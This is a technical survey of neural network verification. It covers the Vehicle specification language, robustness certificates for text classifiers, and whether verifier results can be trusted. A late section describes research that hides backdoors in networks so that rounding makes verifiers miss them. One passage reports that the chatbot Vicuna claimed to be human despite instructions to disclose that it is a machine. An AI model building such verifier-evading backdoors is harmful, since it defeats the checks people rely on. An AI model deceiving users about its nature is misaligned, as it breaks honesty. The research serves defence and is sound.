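| In metres | In the network's numbers |
|---|---|
| A reading of 3.25 | 0.90625 |
| A reading of −3.25 | 0.09375 |
| Too far one way: expression ≥ 1.25 | y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25 |
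| Too far the other way: expression ≤ −1.25 | y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75 |

Vehicle produces one query for each kind of violation. If Marabou proves that neither has a solution, the property holds.

A developer who wrote the query by hand and forgot the scaling could wrongly conclude that a controller is safe. For example, a controller that always outputs −0.5 would pass, because with scaled inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625 the unconverted expression y + 2x₀ − x₁ always lies between −1.22 and 1.22. In the car, this controller would add to the sideways velocity at every step. Even without wind or sensor errors, the car would be 5 metres from the centre after five steps.

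### Eliminating the developer's variables

The compiler can easily convert a single reading, but in general it has to solve equations. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives the example of a specification with two positive numbers, a₀ and a₁, whose sum x₀ and difference x₁ are the network's inputs. VNN-LIB, the standard query format for verifiers, does not allow a₀ and a₁ as variables. The compiler therefore solves x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁ for a₀ and a₁, and replaces the conditions a₀ > 0 and a₁ > 0 with (x₀ + x₁)/2 > 0 and (x₀ − x₁)/2 > 0.

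For a digit image with 784 pixels, solving such equations by standard elimination could take about 784³, or nearly 500 million, operations. The compiler avoids this in common cases by first trying to solve for a whole image at once. In a robustness specification, the network's input is the original image plus a perturbation, so the perturbation is the input minus the image. The compiler can therefore turn the condition on the perturbation into a condition on the input. If ε is 0.05 and a pixel has brightness 0.98 in the original image, that pixel must lie between 0.93 and 1, the brightest possible value, in the input. In tests with 100 to 6,000 inputs, the time for compiling robustness specifications grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. Without this shortcut, compilation soon became impractical.

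Vehicle can't make a verifier more powerful, so it has to reject some specifications that it can express:

- **Non-linear conditions.** Marabou accepts only linear constraints. A limit on the controller's output multiplied by the current reading would therefore fail.
- **Alternating quantifiers.** "For every previous reading there is a current reading at which the controller does nothing" mixes "for every" with "there is". Verifiers can only search for one input that meets a list of conditions.
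- **Inputs that the compiler cannot solve for.** If the network receives the square of a reading, a compiler with only a linear equation solver cannot recover the reading.

Some of the group's specifications run to more than 300 lines, so rejecting one without explanation would be of little help. When the problem is a non-linear condition or alternating quantifiers, Vehicle's type checker rechecks the specification under special rules to find the parts responsible, which the error message can then identify.

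### Training, verification and proof from one text

For training, Vehicle uses one of the differentiable logics from the previous section to turn the property into a loss function, which a developer can add to ordinary training code. If Marabou then finds a violation during verification, Vehicle converts it back into the original units, so a car designer would see readings in metres.

The third output is a file for Agda, the interactive theorem prover in which the group first proved the car's safety. The file declares the controller as a function with unknown contents and states that the controller has the property. The person writing the proof can use that statement in the induction above without handling the 20,000 nodes.

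Agda relies on Vehicle to check the statement, and Vehicle looks up the stored result in a proof cache. The cache also holds a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file does. If somebody retrains the network, the hashes no longer match and the proof fails until Vehicle verifies the new version. Storing the result matters because Agda users recheck their files several times a minute, while a single verification can take hours.

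Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the loss and the verifier queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense", so the training target and the verified property should match. They had not proved a similar result for the export to theorem provers. The theorem prover also accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, because Vehicle gives it no proof to check.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

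Vehicle's tutorial applies the language to the ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues had verified with Reluplex. These networks score each possible piece of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The property is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

The specification defines "directly ahead" as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 and an angle of at most 0.06 radians to either side. "Approaching" means a heading of at least 3.10 radians, nearly opposite to the user's own course, and speeds of at least 980 and 960. Before the network receives these numbers, the specification subtracts a mean from each and divides the result by that input's range, so the distance of 1,500 becomes −0.304 and the speed of 980 becomes 0.275. Hardly anyone could tell whether these scaled values were right, though a pilot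 could check the original figures.

This property fails for the tutorial's network, and Vehicle returns a counterexample with the other aircraft at a distance of 1,799.99 and both speeds at their minimum. The heading is 3.0999973, slightly below the lower limit of 3.10, so strictly speaking the input is outside the specified region, presumably because of rounding.

The tutorial also contains a mistake that readers can catch only if the specification is readable. Its comments give the speeds in metres per second, but 980 metres per second is almost three times the speed of sound, so the original units are almost certainly feet. Vehicle's type checker does not catch such errors because it treats metres, feet and scaled numbers alike. It does check the sizes of lists, so it would reject a specification that asked for a sixth measurement when the network takes five. But it would accept one that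 left out the scaling step, because raw and scaled inputs have the same type.

### DNNV and CAISAR

Most developers write VNN-LIB queries directly or generate them with a script. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that robustness around a single digit image can be stated in one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The format also had no formal definition at the time, so nobody could prove that a tool used it correctly.

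DNNV, which is based on Python, and CAISAR, from France's atomic energy commission, also offer higher-level languages. CAISAR builds on WhyML, an established language for verifying ordinary programs. Cordeiro and colleagues include a CAISAR developer, which makes their comparison more useful than one by Vehicle's developers alone. They report that CAISAR connects to far more verifiers than Vehicle does. It can also combine several of them on one problem. Vehicle is better at catching mismatched input sizes before verification starts and at linking the results to a larger proof.

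Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey are harsher, saying that both rivals allow only limited transformations of the inputs, so a developer often cannot include the scaling step and write the rest in metres. They also say that a specification in these languages can use only one network, and only once. That would rule out a property such as "a higher reading never leads to a higher output", which compares two runs of the same network. But Cordeiro and colleagues say that CAISAR can handle specifications with several networks. They may be counting a workaround that Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey mention, in which developers merge several networks into one file. The three object that the developer then verifies a different file from the one in use.

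CAISAR looks like the better choice for checking an image classifier with the strongest available verifiers. Vehicle has the advantage in problems like the car, where the property of the network is only one step in a longer argument. Daggitt and colleagues note that CAISAR cannot export results to a theorem prover.

### Vehicle in 2026

By 2026 Vehicle could export specifications to four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and the commercial Imandra. Each export needed fewer than 1,000 lines of code in the compiler, compared with about 60,000 for the links to training and verification software. The group proved the car's safety in all four. Only Agda and Rocq have the proof cache, so in the other two nothing warns the user if the network file changes after verification.

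The compiler now produces queries in version 2.0 of the standard format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines the format formally, also in Agda, which resolves one of Cordeiro and colleagues' complaints. Vehicle still has no quick search for counterexamples by gradient methods, but Daggitt (2026) says in the talk *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* that one is coming soon. Daggitt also counts 22 contributors from seven universities and names Schlumberger's research division in Cambridge among the users.

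A theorem prover has to accept what Vehicle exports, so a translation error could undermine the whole proof. Daggitt and colleagues consider this risk low because the language is small, but in the Rocq file for the car, as printed in their appendix, the scaling function lacks a pair of brackets. It computes x + 4/8 instead of (x + 4)/8, so a reading of 3.25 becomes 3.75 rather than 0.90625, and the Rocq proof relies on an assumption about the network that Marabou did not check. The Agda version has the brackets.

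The most ambitious application so far is a neural network controller that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) aims to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the controller gives. The network's inputs are the patient's current vancomycin concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. After a dose, the concentration rises and then falls along exponential curves, which Marabou cannot handle.

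The researchers avoided the curves by considering only the peak, whose height is proportional to the dose. For the patient constants in their exported file, a dose D raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415 × D, and the limit is 30. The network therefore has to satisfy

current concentration + 0.0415 × D ≤ 30,

which is linear. At a concentration of 20, for example, any dose up to about 240 is safe. A proof in Rocq, about 1,200 lines long, covers the rest. It requires enough time between doses for each one to pass its peak. Earlier doses are then already wearing off when the next one arrives, so the total can never exceed the concentration at that moment plus the new peak.

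The result has several weak points. Marabou could not handle the strict inequalities, so Sirman and colleagues split the property in two. In the top 1% of the allowed range, the network must output a dose below 0.001, which counts as zero. The total concentration in the theorem also includes only the doses that the controller has given, not the drug already in the patient's blood at the start, although that drug affects the choice of the first dose.

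More importantly, Sirman and colleagues did not test whether the network treats patients well. They trained it on 50 simulated patients to show that a network could satisfy the property. A controller that let patients die of their infections by giving them almost no drug would also satisfy it.

### An image classifier

The car and the drug controller have a few inputs with clear meanings, but the method is harder to apply to a camera. Suppose a network classifies the camera's photographs, and the system property is that the car stops at every red light. The solution property is that the network outputs "red" for every photograph of a red light. Lemma 1 seems easy to prove, since the car will stop if the software brakes whenever the network outputs "red". But nobody can write a formula for the set of all photographs of red lights, which the solution property refers to.

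Vehicle can express the usual substitute, a specification that loads a set of labelled images and requires the network to give the right label for every valid image within ε of each one. The scaling is simple (an ε of 8 brightness levels becomes 8/255), and a verifier can attempt the proof one image at a time. Lemmas 2 and 3 therefore cause no new difficulty in principle.

However, Lemma 1 now fails. Moving the camera sideways by one pixel, like a small rotation, can put a new photograph outside the region around a stored one, so the network could be robust around every stored image and still misclassify the light in a new one.

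Daggitt and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their method needs a suitable specification and that computer vision and language processing "defy clearly defined correctness criteria". They describe Vehicle as complementary to research that gives statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors.

The car example shows how the two might fit together. Its proof assumes that every reading is within 0.25 metres of the true position, but a real car might get its readings from a camera and a second network. If one reading were wrong by 2 metres, the guaranteed bound on the next position would rise from 3 metres to 1.25 + 4 + 0.25 + 1 = 6.5 metres, far beyond the edge of the road. At ten frames a second, a camera that stayed within 0.25 metres in 99.9% of frames would exceed that error about once every 100 seconds, and the proof would no longer cover the car after the first such error.

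## Robustness of text classifiers under changes of wording

Raising an image's brightness by one level barely changes it, but even the smallest edit to a text, changing a single character, can reverse its meaning, as when "the film is now good" becomes "the film is not good". Yet a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged.

One option is to limit the number of edits. Suppose a text has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), any three of them may change, and each can become any of 50,000 others. There are 161,700 ways to choose the three positions and 50,000³ ways to fill them, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ texts. Testing them all at a million texts a second would take some 640,000 years, and most of them would be gibberish or mean something else. Allowing only synonyms keeps more of the meaning, but 20 words with five synonyms each still give 6²⁰, or almost 4 × 10¹⁵, versions.

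### Word vectors

Neural networks take numbers as input, so a word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a fixed list of numbers, called its vector. Training usually places words near each other if they appear in similar contexts. Researchers can then define a region as before, as all points within ε of a word's vector. But a vocabulary is finite, so almost all points in the space correspond to no word.

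Take an embedding with one number per word, in which "good" is 0.50, "bad" is 0.56 and "great" is 0.62:

- With ε = 0.05, the region around "good" contains infinitely many numbers but no other word. A certificate for "the film was good" then covers only that sentence.
- With ε = 0.07, the region contains "bad". A robust classifier would have to give "the film was bad" the same label.
- To include "great", ε must be at least 0.12, and the region then includes "bad" as well.

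Real embeddings use many more numbers, but "good" and "bad" are still often close together because people use them in the same sentences. Conversely, if the network goes wrong only between 0.52 and 0.53, it is not robust for ε = 0.05, although it misclassifies no actual text.

### The maximal safe radius of a text

The Oxford group first applied its image methods to text. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) let the words at chosen positions change and measured how far their vectors could move before the label changed. They tested convolutional networks and LSTMs, which read a text word by word, on film reviews and news.

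The lower bounds come from linear relaxation and hold for every point in the region, whether or not it represents a word. The upper bounds come from Monte Carlo tree search, which tried up to 10,000 nearby words at each position, with a filter to remove ungrammatical replacements. The table shows results for 50-dimensional embeddings and gives the lower bound as a fraction of the embedding's diameter, the largest possible distance within it.

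| Texts | Embedding | Lower bound | Texts where one substitution changed the label | Words where one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | Trained for the task | 0.055 | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Long film reviews | GloVe | 0.018 | 39.7% | 5.1% |
| Short film reviews | Trained for the task | 0.004 | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Short film reviews | GloVe | 0.007 | 81.1% | 37.4% |
| Short news items | GloVe | 0.001 | 96.5% | 34.0% |

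GloVe is a general-purpose embedding based on which words occur together. For short reviews with GloVe, the average upper bound was 0.646 and the lower bound was 0.007. The upper bound is this high because La Malfa and colleagues counted a word at the full diameter whenever their search found no substitution that changed the label. Without those words, the average distance for the substitutions that did change the label was only about 0.05.

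The strongest certificates came from very small embeddings. With ten numbers per word, the lower bound for some words in long reviews exceeded the diameter, so replacing one of those words with any other, sensible or not, could not change the label. This guarantee applies to real texts and does not depend on what the distances mean. Such guarantees become rare as embeddings grow. On short reviews, the average lower bound fell from 0.278 with five numbers per word to 0.002 with 100.

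Some of the label changes were plain errors. Replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" changed the label from positive to negative. Others are harder to judge. Replacing "many" with "worst" in another positive review also made the label negative, and a person might well agree with the new label. Both kinds of change count as failures when the radius is calculated.

### Semantic robustness

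La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argued that researchers had copied the definition of robustness from work on images and were measuring the wrong thing. A classifier that is robust to word substitution around "the movie was good" will also handle "the film was nice", but this does not guarantee that it will handle "an enjoyable thriller". Word substitution also leaves out negation, sarcasm and most of what makes language difficult.

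Their alternative starts from a linguistic rule that turns a text into a set of new texts containing some phenomenon, such as negation. The correct label may change, in which case the classifier has to predict the new one. A classifier with accuracy p on ordinary texts is semantically robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the new texts is at least p − τ, for a small tolerance τ that the user chooses.

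Few rules of this kind are easy to automate, so the pair wrote templates with known labels and filled their gaps from word lists. One negation template produces sentences like "This horror movie is not very boring", labelled "positive". A sarcasm template, labelled "negative", contains advice to throw the film into the ocean "and thank me later". Some labels are debatable, since "not very boring" is weak praise.

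La Malfa and Kwiatkowska then compared ordinary networks with networks trained to be robust in the older sense, using interval bounds on a box of size ε around each word vector. The networks were all small, with about 40,000 parameters, and classified film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives their accuracy on the templates, where guessing would score 50%.

| Phenomenon | Fully connected: ordinary | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | Convolutional: ordinary | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
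|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 40% | 39% | 42% | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| Mixed sentiment | 47% | 29% | 28% | 48% | 54% | 45% |
| Sarcasm | 51% | 43% | 44% | 48% | 64% | 17% |

The ordinary networks scored about 90% on normal reviews, so their accuracy there was a poor guide to how they handled these sentences. Robust training did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse, though the convolutional networks' sarcasm scores varied too much between training runs to support firm conclusions.

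This experiment is weaker evidence against substitution robustness than it seems. The ordinary networks failed as well, so robust training was not the cause. The boxes were also tiny. Even ε = 0.01 is only 0.3% of the embedding's diameter (about 3.17), so many boxes may have contained no second word. The experiment shows that robustness in small boxes does not make a network handle negation correctly, but it hardly tests networks that are robust to real synonyms.

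BERT, a much larger language model that Google had pre-trained on a lot of text, matched the small networks on normal reviews, at 90%, and did far better on negation (79%), mixed sentiment (70%) and sarcasm (85%). La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that pre-training mattered more than depth, because a very deep LSTM without it reached only 58% on negation.

The verdict on BERT also depends heavily on the test sentences. With τ = 0.05, it needs 85% to count as semantically robust. It fails on the negation templates but just passes, with 85.5%, on negated sentences collected by other researchers. Semantic robustness is an average over test sentences, so a classifier can have it and still fail on many of them. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska gave up worst-case proof for a property that is closer to what people want.

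### Regions built from paraphrases

The Edinburgh group tried to keep the proof and choose better regions. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) describes its tool, and *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full method. (NLP stands for natural language processing.) A language model first turns a whole sentence into one vector, called a sentence embedding. A small network with 128 hidden units then takes 30 numbers as input and chooses between two classes. The verifier examines only this small network, not the language model.

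The group wanted a filter that could screen a chatbot's incoming questions for those needing a controlled answer. One of its two datasets, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 questions, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. Some laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is one. When the researchers instructed the chatbot Vicuna to do so, it still claimed to be human at least five times. The other dataset has 2,917 questions from Reddit, about half of them medical.

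For each question in the class to be caught, the method builds a region as follows:

1. Generate variants of the question with typing errors, changed words or a language model's paraphrases.
2. Convert the question and its variants into vectors.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all of these vectors.

If each sentence is represented by two numbers, the smallest box containing the vectors (0.20, 0.50), (0.30, 0.40) and (0.25, 0.70) runs from 0.20 to 0.30 in one direction and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. The method rotates the data before drawing the box, which can make the box much smaller. For example, the smallest box around the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) is a square of area 4, but after a rotation the points lie along one axis and the box has no area.

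Casadio and colleagues compared these boxes with plain cubes of size ε. They measured the share of regions a verifier could prove robust and the share of newly generated variants that fell inside them.

| Region | Robot: proved | Robot: variants inside | Medical: proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
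| Boxes around variants | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless. For the medical questions, they contained ten of 11,209 variants. Reporting only the 97.9% figure would be very misleading, so the group wants papers to publish both figures. The boxes around variants do better than cubes of similar volume on both measures.

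Marabou proves more boxes than the verifier used for the table. Training the network against the worst points in the boxes raised the share that Marabou proved from 11.7% to 45.1% for robot questions and from 61.6% to 82.2% for medical ones. α,β-CROWN reached 88.4% on the medical boxes.

The table counts variants in every region, proved or not, so 47.7% is not the share of robot questions with a guarantee. In a later experiment the group counted only proved boxes, which contained at most 21.7% of the robot variants and 70.6% of the medical ones. Even these figures may be too high, because the totals, 44,013 and 15,530 variants, exactly match the numbers generated to build the boxes. If they are the same sentences, the result mostly reflects how many boxes were proved, not how well they capture new wordings. Both experiments used variants of questions in the dataset, but people will also ask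 questions that resemble none of them.

### Verified regions that contain the wrong meaning

A proof that the network gives one label to every vector in a box does not show that the label is correct for every sentence whose vector falls in that box. The embedding gap is harder to close here than in the car example, where the software could convert any scaled reading back into metres. Nobody can convert an arbitrary sentence vector back into a sentence, or therefore list the sentences a box contains.

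A verified box can contain a wrong sentence because the language model maps it to a vector close to those of unrelated sentences, or because a bad paraphrase enlarged the box. In one example from the dataset, the user says they like to chat to a human and asks "are you one?" Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about being a machine. If that sentence is in a verified box, the network is guaranteed to misclassify it.

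Two annotators checked samples of these paraphrases. For the robot questions, one judged that the original label no longer applied to 20% and the other judged that it no longer applied to 24%, but they often disagreed about which ones.

Casadio and colleagues also searched the proved boxes for variants of questions from the other class. In the worst case they found some in three of 3,400 robot boxes and none in the medical boxes, and they concluded that the problem exists but is not severe. Only about 744 of those 3,400 boxes had passed verification, so the rate among proved boxes is about 0.4%, rather than the published 0.09%. More importantly, the search could not detect bad paraphrases of genuine robot questions, because these count as members of the right class. If about one paraphrase in five is wrong, far more boxes probably contain a wrong sentence.

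How much this matters depends on which questions the boxes are meant to contain. If they are meant for questions the filter should catch, a harmless question in one of them gets an unnecessary canned reply. If a developer instead verified boxes meant for safe questions, a dangerous question in one of them would certainly get through.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

The Edinburgh datasets became safeNLP, the verification competition's set of sentence classifiers. The 2026 competition, which α,β-CROWN won again, still used it (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The networks in safeNLP are tiny compared with BERT, which has 110 million parameters, so success on them is weak evidence that a verifier could handle a whole language model.

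In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied the boxes to larger guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content, built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew boxes around the vectors that 10,000 toxic texts produced just before the last layer. That layer only computes a weighted sum and applies an increasing function to it, so interval arithmetic gives the exact lowest score in a box, which occurs at one corner. For example, suppose the weights are 2 and −1, there is no bias, and the box spans 0.5 to 1 in the first dimension and 0 to 0.8 in the second. The lowest sum is then 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, which gives a score of 0.55, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 classifies every point in the box as harmful. If the first dimension's lower limit were 0.3, the lowest sum would be −0.2 and the score 0.45, and the proof would fail.

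Verification failed for every box on all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues call the results "safety holes", but they could not produce a prompt for any of them, and the corner of a box may match no prompt. The boxes also missed many toxic texts. A single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of those held back for testing.

Other recent work still depends on distances between vectors. *S-GBT* (2026) certifies classifiers against synonym swaps but treats a word's nearest neighbours in the embedding as its synonyms, so "bad" could again count as a synonym of "good". *CluCERT* (2025) uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. Smoothing works with much larger models, but its guarantees usually hold only with high probability, and they apply to the voting procedure rather than to the original classifier.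 Closeness in one embedding also does not guarantee closeness in another. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) analyses paraphrases that stay near the original under a strong reference model but change a financial classifier's label.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) comes closer to La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's concern. It uses two lists of edits for each text, one of edits that preserve the meaning and one of edits that change it, for example by adding a negation. With a good embedding, the text's vector should move little under the first list and a lot under the second. If paraphrases move the vector by at most 0.2 and negations move it by at least 0.5, the two groups are clearly separate. An embedding that gave every text the same vector would fail this test despite being perfectly stable. The guarantee covers only the listed edits,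 so it still depends on someone writing good lists.

Newer language models handle many changes of wording well, though the evidence for this comes from testing. In *FLUKE*'s sentiment tests (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had failure rates of 0% to 4% for six kinds of change, including spelling errors, capital letters and different text lengths, compared with 0% to 6% for BERT. The confidence intervals suggest about 100 texts per test, so a measured failure rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of around 3%. These tests cover only the choice of a label. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb's *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) covers generated text by checking properties of a model's most likely continuations.

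## Whether the verifier itself can be trusted

Verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN are large programs written for speed. If one of them reports an adversarial example, the user can run that input through the network and see whether the label changes. If it reports that none exists, the user normally gets nothing to check and has to trust the answer. There are three ways in which a system can fail despite such a result:

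- The verifier has a bug, or rounding errors in its own calculations lead to a false result.
- The proof is correct for a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded ones.
- The deployed program is not the one that the verifier examined, for example because somebody converted or retrained the network afterwards.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

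Most neural networks run in single precision, a format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Near 10⁸, the numbers it can store are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. A computer working from left to right therefore gets

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives 1 both times.

Networks rarely contain sums this extreme. If a neuron adds up 100 terms between −1 and 1, the rounding error from adding them is at most about 0.0006, whatever the order. An error that small is unlikely to change a label with a margin of 0.1, although later layers can magnify it. But a verifier usually proves only that the margin stays above 0, which leaves no room for error.

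Rounding can also produce false alarms. Cordeiro and colleagues mention competition benchmarks where a verifier reported a counterexample that did not exist in the floating-point version of the same network.

### Certified networks that misbehaved

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit the difference between real numbers and their rounded floating-point values. They developed a search for inputs on which a certified network violates its certificate when it runs in floating point. They considered an attacker who can only choose the inputs to a fixed network, and a stronger one who can also choose its weights.

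Zombori and colleagues (2021) hid a backdoor in a network and designed it so that numerical errors in a verifier's optimisation software would make the verifier miss it. *No Soundness in the Real World* repeated this attack on eight verifier setups, and three missed the backdoor.

That 2025 paper, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, describes a different attack, which works even if the verifier makes no numerical errors. The researchers took a digit classifier trained to be robust and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The sum depends on the precision or the order of the additions, and the wrong value switches on a backdoor that changes the labels. Accuracy was 98.11% with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on. On a graphics processor, one of these networks got almost every image wrong when it processed them one at a time, but almost every image right in batches of ten, with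 the same weights.

The researchers then ran ten verifier setups on the altered networks, including several versions of the CROWN method behind α,β-CROWN. All ten detected the easiest of the three backdoors that depend on order, but none detected the hardest of these or the backdoor that depends on precision. The hardest order-dependent backdoor, however, never switched on in the eight environments the researchers tried.

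Making the verifier's arithmetic more exact doesn't solve this problem. If the backdoor switches on only when the sum is 0, an exact verifier would correctly calculate that the sum is 1 and report the network safe, but the deployed network could still get 0. If the deployed system always adds in the same known order, the verifier can compute interval bounds in that order with the same rounding. But a graphics processor divides a long sum among many small processors, and the order can vary between runs. The researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, and they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem.

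Integer arithmetic would avoid this problem, since integers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits the format. Many developers convert networks to 8-bit integers to save memory. However, Marabou and α,β-CROWN analyze networks using real-number arithmetic, so verifying the converted network requires different methods.

### From the verified file to the running program

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for all the differences, including rounding, between the network that a verifier examines and the one that runs. Verifiers generally read networks in ONNX, an exchange format, so a developer first has to convert the trained network, often by hand and without proof that the two versions agree. ONNX has no formal definition. Its documentation describes convolution, the main operation in image networks, in one sentence without a formula.

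Software can change the calculation again when the network runs, for example by merging two layers to save time or by choosing between several algorithms for the same convolution depending on the workload. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one study in which the same training run gave accuracies 2.9% apart on different platforms. In another, the difference was 6% for a whole image recognition system, but that figure includes camera noise.

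Vehicle's proof cache detects later changes to the verified file, but not errors in the conversion that produced it or changes the runtime software makes after loading it.

In principle, a developer could verify the low-level code that actually runs, using existing tools for ordinary software. But according to Cordeiro and colleagues, these tools struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code.

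### Proof certificates

A large verifier is too complicated to prove correct, but it can supply evidence for each result that a much smaller program can check. For linear inequalities, the evidence is a short list of numbers. Suppose a verifier reports that no x and y satisfy all three of these conditions:

- x ≥ 1
- y ≥ 2
- x + y ≤ 2.5

The constraints x ≥ 1, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 2.5 cannot all hold, because adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 3. A program can check this if all three are written in the same direction, as −x ≤ −1, −y ≤ −2 and x + y ≤ 2.5. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. The certificate consists of the multipliers (1, 1, 1).

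If the third condition were 2x + y ≤ 3.5, the multipliers would be (2, 1, 1), and the sum would again be 0 ≤ −0.5. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite list of such inequalities has no solution. Finding them can take a lot of work, but a checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that all the variables cancel, and that the number left on the right is below 0 (*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, 2025).

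### How Marabou produces proofs

ReLUs are not linear, so a proof about a network also has to record how the verifier split the problem into cases. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this to Marabou. Their example is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = ReLU(−2f).

The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. It can't, because f is never negative and y is therefore always 0. Marabou's proof has three cases:

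| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 | Not needed | x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0, but it is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Passes its input on | Returns 0 | y is 0, but it must be at least 0.25 |
| Passes its input on | Passes its input on | −2(x₁ − x₂) must be at least 0, but it is at most −2 |

The proof is a tree. Each branching point splits on a ReLU, and each end point, or leaf, holds either multipliers that produce the contradiction or the name of a variable whose limits already conflict. A checker confirms that the tree starts from the right problem, that every split covers both possibilities for a ReLU in the network, and that every leaf contains a real contradiction. These checks don't depend on how Marabou chose the splits.

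Isac and colleagues tested this on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. Marabou reported that a property held in 113 cases. The proofs for these cases had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected only 77 of them. A slower, more precise SMT solver then showed, in under 20 seconds each, that those 77 subproblems had no solution, so all 113 answers were right even though some of the proofs were faulty.

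Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. The group measured this with some features switched off, because it had not yet extended proof production to all of Marabou's ways of tightening bounds. The proofs also do not cover the preprocessing that Marabou does before its search.

Proof size is a harder limit. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, describes the proofs as extremely large, which limits their use. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Better engineering can shorten many proofs, but a method that gave short proofs for every safe network would prove that NP = coNP. Whether the two classes are equal is a major open question in complexity theory,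 and most experts expect that they are not.

### A checker in Imandra

Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it could have bugs and rounding errors of its own. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement that calculates with exact numbers and whose correctness they could prove. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program they proved correct is also the program that runs. The team included Komendantskaya and others at Heriot-Watt, and members of the group that develops Marabou.

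Their main theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the problem at its root has no solution. The argument has two parts:

1. At a leaf, valid multipliers rule out every solution. This is the easier direction of Farkas' lemma. The harder direction, that multipliers always exist, isn't needed, because a missing certificate only leads to a rejection.
2. At a split, any solution to the original problem must also solve at least one of the two cases. If neither case has a solution, the original problem has none.

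A slip in the published paper shows why machine checking is useful. As printed, the lemma about ReLU splits limits the ReLU's input to at most 0 in both cases. That would make the lemma false, since an input of 1 would fit neither case. The Imandra code has the correct limits.

Desmartin and colleagues tried the checker on two small networks, one that predicts vehicle collisions and one that controls a robot. They left out proofs of 5 MB or more.

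| | Collision network | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time to verify | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The paper reports a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times, but this compares checking time with verification time, so doing both takes between five and six times as long as verification alone. The group attributes part of the difference to exact arithmetic and part to data structures that make proofs easier but programs slower, so a faster version seems possible.

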